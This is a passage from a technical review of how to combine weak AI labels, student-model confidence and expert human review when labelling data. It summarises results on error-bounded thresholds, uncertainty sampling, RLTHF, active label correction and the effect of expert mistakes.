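The fixed threshold exceeded the 5% limit on two of the four tasks, and the confidence scores would not have revealed this. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that more expert labels are saved. The AI made slightly more errors on ImageNet than on misinformation but saved three times as many expert labels, probably because the image classifier's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did.

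A second model can help when the first one's confidence is weak. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A trained router that chose between them for each article, and also learned a new confidence score, saved 42%. Recalibrating GPT-4o's confidence within groups of news sources raised its savings only from 13.7% to 16.7%.

The sample has to be large enough for the bound to be useful. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert evaluations to decide which answers from an AI workflow can go out without a human check. Raising the number of evaluations from 1,000 to 5,000 increased the share of automated answers from 2.5% to 24.2%, with no change to the AI. With few evaluations, the method can't rule out a high error rate, so it releases very few answers without a check.

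*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to three sources of labels, which is closer to having a supervisor, a student and an expert. A fast model labels the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those with intermediate uncertainty, and people label the rest. On 500 maths problems, with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, this method cut the labelling cost by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, and kept errors under 5%. Uncertainty scores from the model's probabilities worked better than asking the model how sure it was.

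None of these guarantees involves a student trained on weak labels, but in principle they apply to one, because the method doesn't depend on where the confidence score comes from. They limit the error rate only across the whole dataset. If a tenth of the items are hard, half of their labels could be wrong and the overall error rate could still be within a 5% limit, so hard items need their own sample and threshold.

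### Do expert labels teach the student more where it is unsure?

In the closest weak-to-strong experiment, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a labelling budget between cheap weak labels and expensive correct ones to train the best student. Their supervisor was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, and their student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A correct label cost 1 dollar in an invented currency, and the results below assume that a weak label cost 10 cents.

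The student first trained on weak labels and then on a separate set of correctly labelled items. In one version, called uncertainty sampling, the items given correct labels were those on which the weakly trained student was closest to 50–50. The table gives the student's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three yes/no language tasks (HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA), with the standard deviation over three training runs. Each figure is for the mix of weak and correct labels that worked best within the budget.

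| Budget (dollars) | No selection | Weak share of labels | Uncertainty sampling | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 ± 3 | 100% | 60 ± 2 | 100% |
| 65 | 70 ± 2 | 100% | 70 ± 2 | 100% |
| 257 | 77 ± 2 | 90% | 79 ± 1 | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82 ± 2 | 30% | 82 ± 2 | 90% |
| 4,097 | 87 ± 1 | 0% | 87 ± 1 | 0% |

Uncertainty sampling gained two points at the 257-dollar budget and nothing elsewhere, but most of the budgets don't test it. At the two smallest budgets, the best plan was to buy only weak labels, so there were no correct labels to allocate. At the largest, the best plan used no weak labels, so there was no weakly trained student whose uncertainty could guide the choice. The other two budgets gave the two-point gain and a tie. With three runs and standard deviations of one and two points, the gain could easily be chance.

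Adding two weakly labelled examples to each prompt was simpler and helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget and from 82% to 84% at $1,025. The auxiliary confidence loss didn't help at any budget.

The experiment also provides little evidence about confident disagreement. Uncertainty sampling uses only the student's own probability, not whether it contradicts a weak label, so it would never send the expert an item whose label the student confidently rejects. And because the experiment measured the student's accuracy on new questions, the results don't show how many supervisor errors the expert labels would have found.

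The items a model is unsure about may not be the best ones to teach it from. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026), models improved more when they trained on examples they already translated well than on ones they translated badly, possibly because some of the difficult examples were noisy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing preference data by the model's uncertainty gave little or no benefit over random choice, though it tested only one selection method on two datasets, with models of at most 7 billion parameters.

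A correct label teaches the student most when the student would otherwise have learned something wrong, especially if the correction carries over to other items. When the student already disagrees with a weak label confidently and correctly, an expert's confirmation does little more than remove the bad label's influence. By this reasoning, some of the most instructive corrections would be on items that both models get wrong. Sending the expert the items the student is unsure about will catch some of these shared errors, but not the ones where the student is confident.

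### Methods that combine automatic correction with human review

Two methods come close to the routing rule, although neither uses a strong student in the usual sense. Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, started with labels from GPT-3.5 and trained small language models on them. In each round, their method

- replaces labels that the trained model contradicts with very high confidence
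- sends the next most suspicious labels, 2.5% or 5% of the dataset, to a human, whom the experiment simulated with the correct labels
- leaves out some of the remaining labels that the model finds unlikely
- trains a new model on the result.

| Task | Items GPT-3.5 labelled wrongly | Items reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline queries: what does the user want? | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| News sentences: which names appear? | 57.4% | 45% |
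| Does this passage answer the question? | 15.1% | 12.5% |

After these reviews, the trained models came within 1% of models trained on entirely correct labels, even though there were 17–24% fewer reviews than wrong labels. A version without automatic correction or filtering needed 13 rounds instead of 9 on the first two tasks.

With automatic correction, human reviewers found fewer errors per batch than in the plain version, because the model had already dealt with the most obvious ones. But the whole process finished sooner, so comparing the two versions by errors found per review would favour the slower one.

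*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to human preferences between pairs of replies. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. It keeps the best-supported labels and automatically flips the most strongly contradicted ones. People label the next most contradicted pairs, and the process repeats.

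On HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label was about 16 times that of random selection on HH-RLHF and 5 times on TL;DR.

Targeting doesn't explain all of that gain. The method also repeats the human labels several times in the training data and drops doubtful AI labels. When Xu and colleagues removed both steps but kept the targeted human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). With both steps it was 87.7%. If the random baseline didn't use these steps, their absence explains part of its lower accuracy.

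Xu and colleagues consider human review inefficient in the middle of the ranking, where GPT-4o is probably right just over half the time. People would correct more labels among the pairs that the reward model contradicts, but many of those labels could be flipped without review. By the $\min(q, 1-q)$ calculation, a review therefore adds the most accuracy in the middle. Their choice may still be better for training a reward model rather than for label accuracy.

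### When the expert is wrong

The calculations so far assume a perfect expert. If the expert is right with probability $a_e$ and always overrules the models, the gain from reviewing a disagreement is

$$a_e - \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

Suppose the expert in the first example is right 90% of the time. Reviewing the 500 least confident disagreements then adds 200 correct labels instead of 250, for an accuracy of 92%. Reviewing the 500 most confident ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.75%, because the student was already right on 95% of them. If the expert is right on only 60% of the least confident disagreements, as might happen with very specialised questions, reviewing 500 of them adds just 50 correct labels.

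*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) shows that deferring to an expert can lower or raise accuracy, using simulated experts on an image-classification task. The classifier alone was 76.3% accurate. A system that could hand images to a weak expert scored 3.6 points lower, while one that could hand them to a strong expert scored almost 13 points higher.

Whether a label goes to an expert should depend on how much better the expert would do on that item than the models. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about when a small model should call on a larger one. Its score is the larger model's rate of disagreement with the small model, minus its rate of disagreement with itself over repeated answers. If the larger model contradicts the small model's answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time,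 two of its own answers will differ 18% of the time, so the score is 0.72. If it contradicts the small model 60% of the time, its own answers will differ 48% of the time, and the score is 0.12.

This score beat plain disagreement at every budget tested. When the system could send at most 40% of the questions to the larger model, the score also beat perfect knowledge of how likely the small model was to be wrong, because some questions are too hard for both models. Similarly, the items a supervisor is most likely to label wrongly may also be the ones where an expert can help least.

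Expert errors distort the audit too. If 7.3% of the agreed labels are wrong and the expert misjudges 10% of all items, the audit's measured error rate will be about 16%. This is easy to correct if the expert's error rate is known, and having a second expert check part of the audit gives a rough estimate of that rate.

If experts make independent mistakes, a majority of three who are each 90% accurate is right 97% of the time. But with 500 reviews, getting three opinions on each of 166 doubtful disagreements adds about 79 correct labels, while getting one opinion on each of 500 adds 200. Second opinions make more sense once the doubtful items run out, or for the audit, where accuracy matters more than volume. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same annotator again can reduce errors about as well as asking someone else, which avoids the need to recruit more experts. But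 this argument treats mistakes as rare, independent events, and an expert who has misunderstood a category will make the same mistake again.

*ActiveLab* (2023) chooses between labelling a new item and getting another opinion on an old one, based on how many opinions the item already has and how reliable the people who gave them are. It did better than an earlier method from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), which reviews clearly mislabelled items before ambiguous ones to get more from a fixed budget. That order makes sense when every correction needs a person. If the student can correct the clear cases, people are left with the ambiguous ones, each of which may need several opinions.

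An expert can also supply a rule instead of a label. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the experts' written instructions. Experts then labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model used the explanations to revise the instructions. The models' labels were 64.9% accurate with the revised instructions, compared with 57.8% with instructions that the experts had spent six months refining by hand. Simply answering questions about the disagreements resulted in 60.5% accuracy.

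The study compared kinds of expert input, so it doesn't show that explaining disagreements works better than explaining random cases. But an explanation can fix more labels than a single correction can. If the audit finds a mistake that both models keep making, a written rule could fix it on items where the models agree and no expert will check.

### Delay and repeated rounds

If student confidence decides which labels the expert reviews, the expert can't start until the student has trained. Mallen and Belrose call this a notable practical limitation, since training has to stop and wait for labels. The student also has to process many items to find the ones it is unsure about. With random selection, the expert can work before training starts.

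Correcting labels over several rounds usually finds more errors than a single round, because each batch of corrections improves the model that chooses the next. Xu and colleagues gained up to 4.2 points by splitting their human labels over several rounds. They found no clear benefit from very small batches and recommend about two rounds. Taneja and Goel used between 5 and 9 rounds, and the share of flagged labels that were wrong fell over time. They suggest stopping when that share gets too low or when accuracy on a random, human-labelled test set levels off.

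Repetition is also risky because a student that trains on its own adopted answers tends to become surer of them, including the wrong ones. Disagreements also become rarer. Both changes look like progress even if accuracy hasn't changed. Taneja and Goel limit this risk by keeping only the human corrections between rounds and recomputing the automatic ones. An audit sample also guards against it, provided that the student never trains on the audited items and each round draws new ones.
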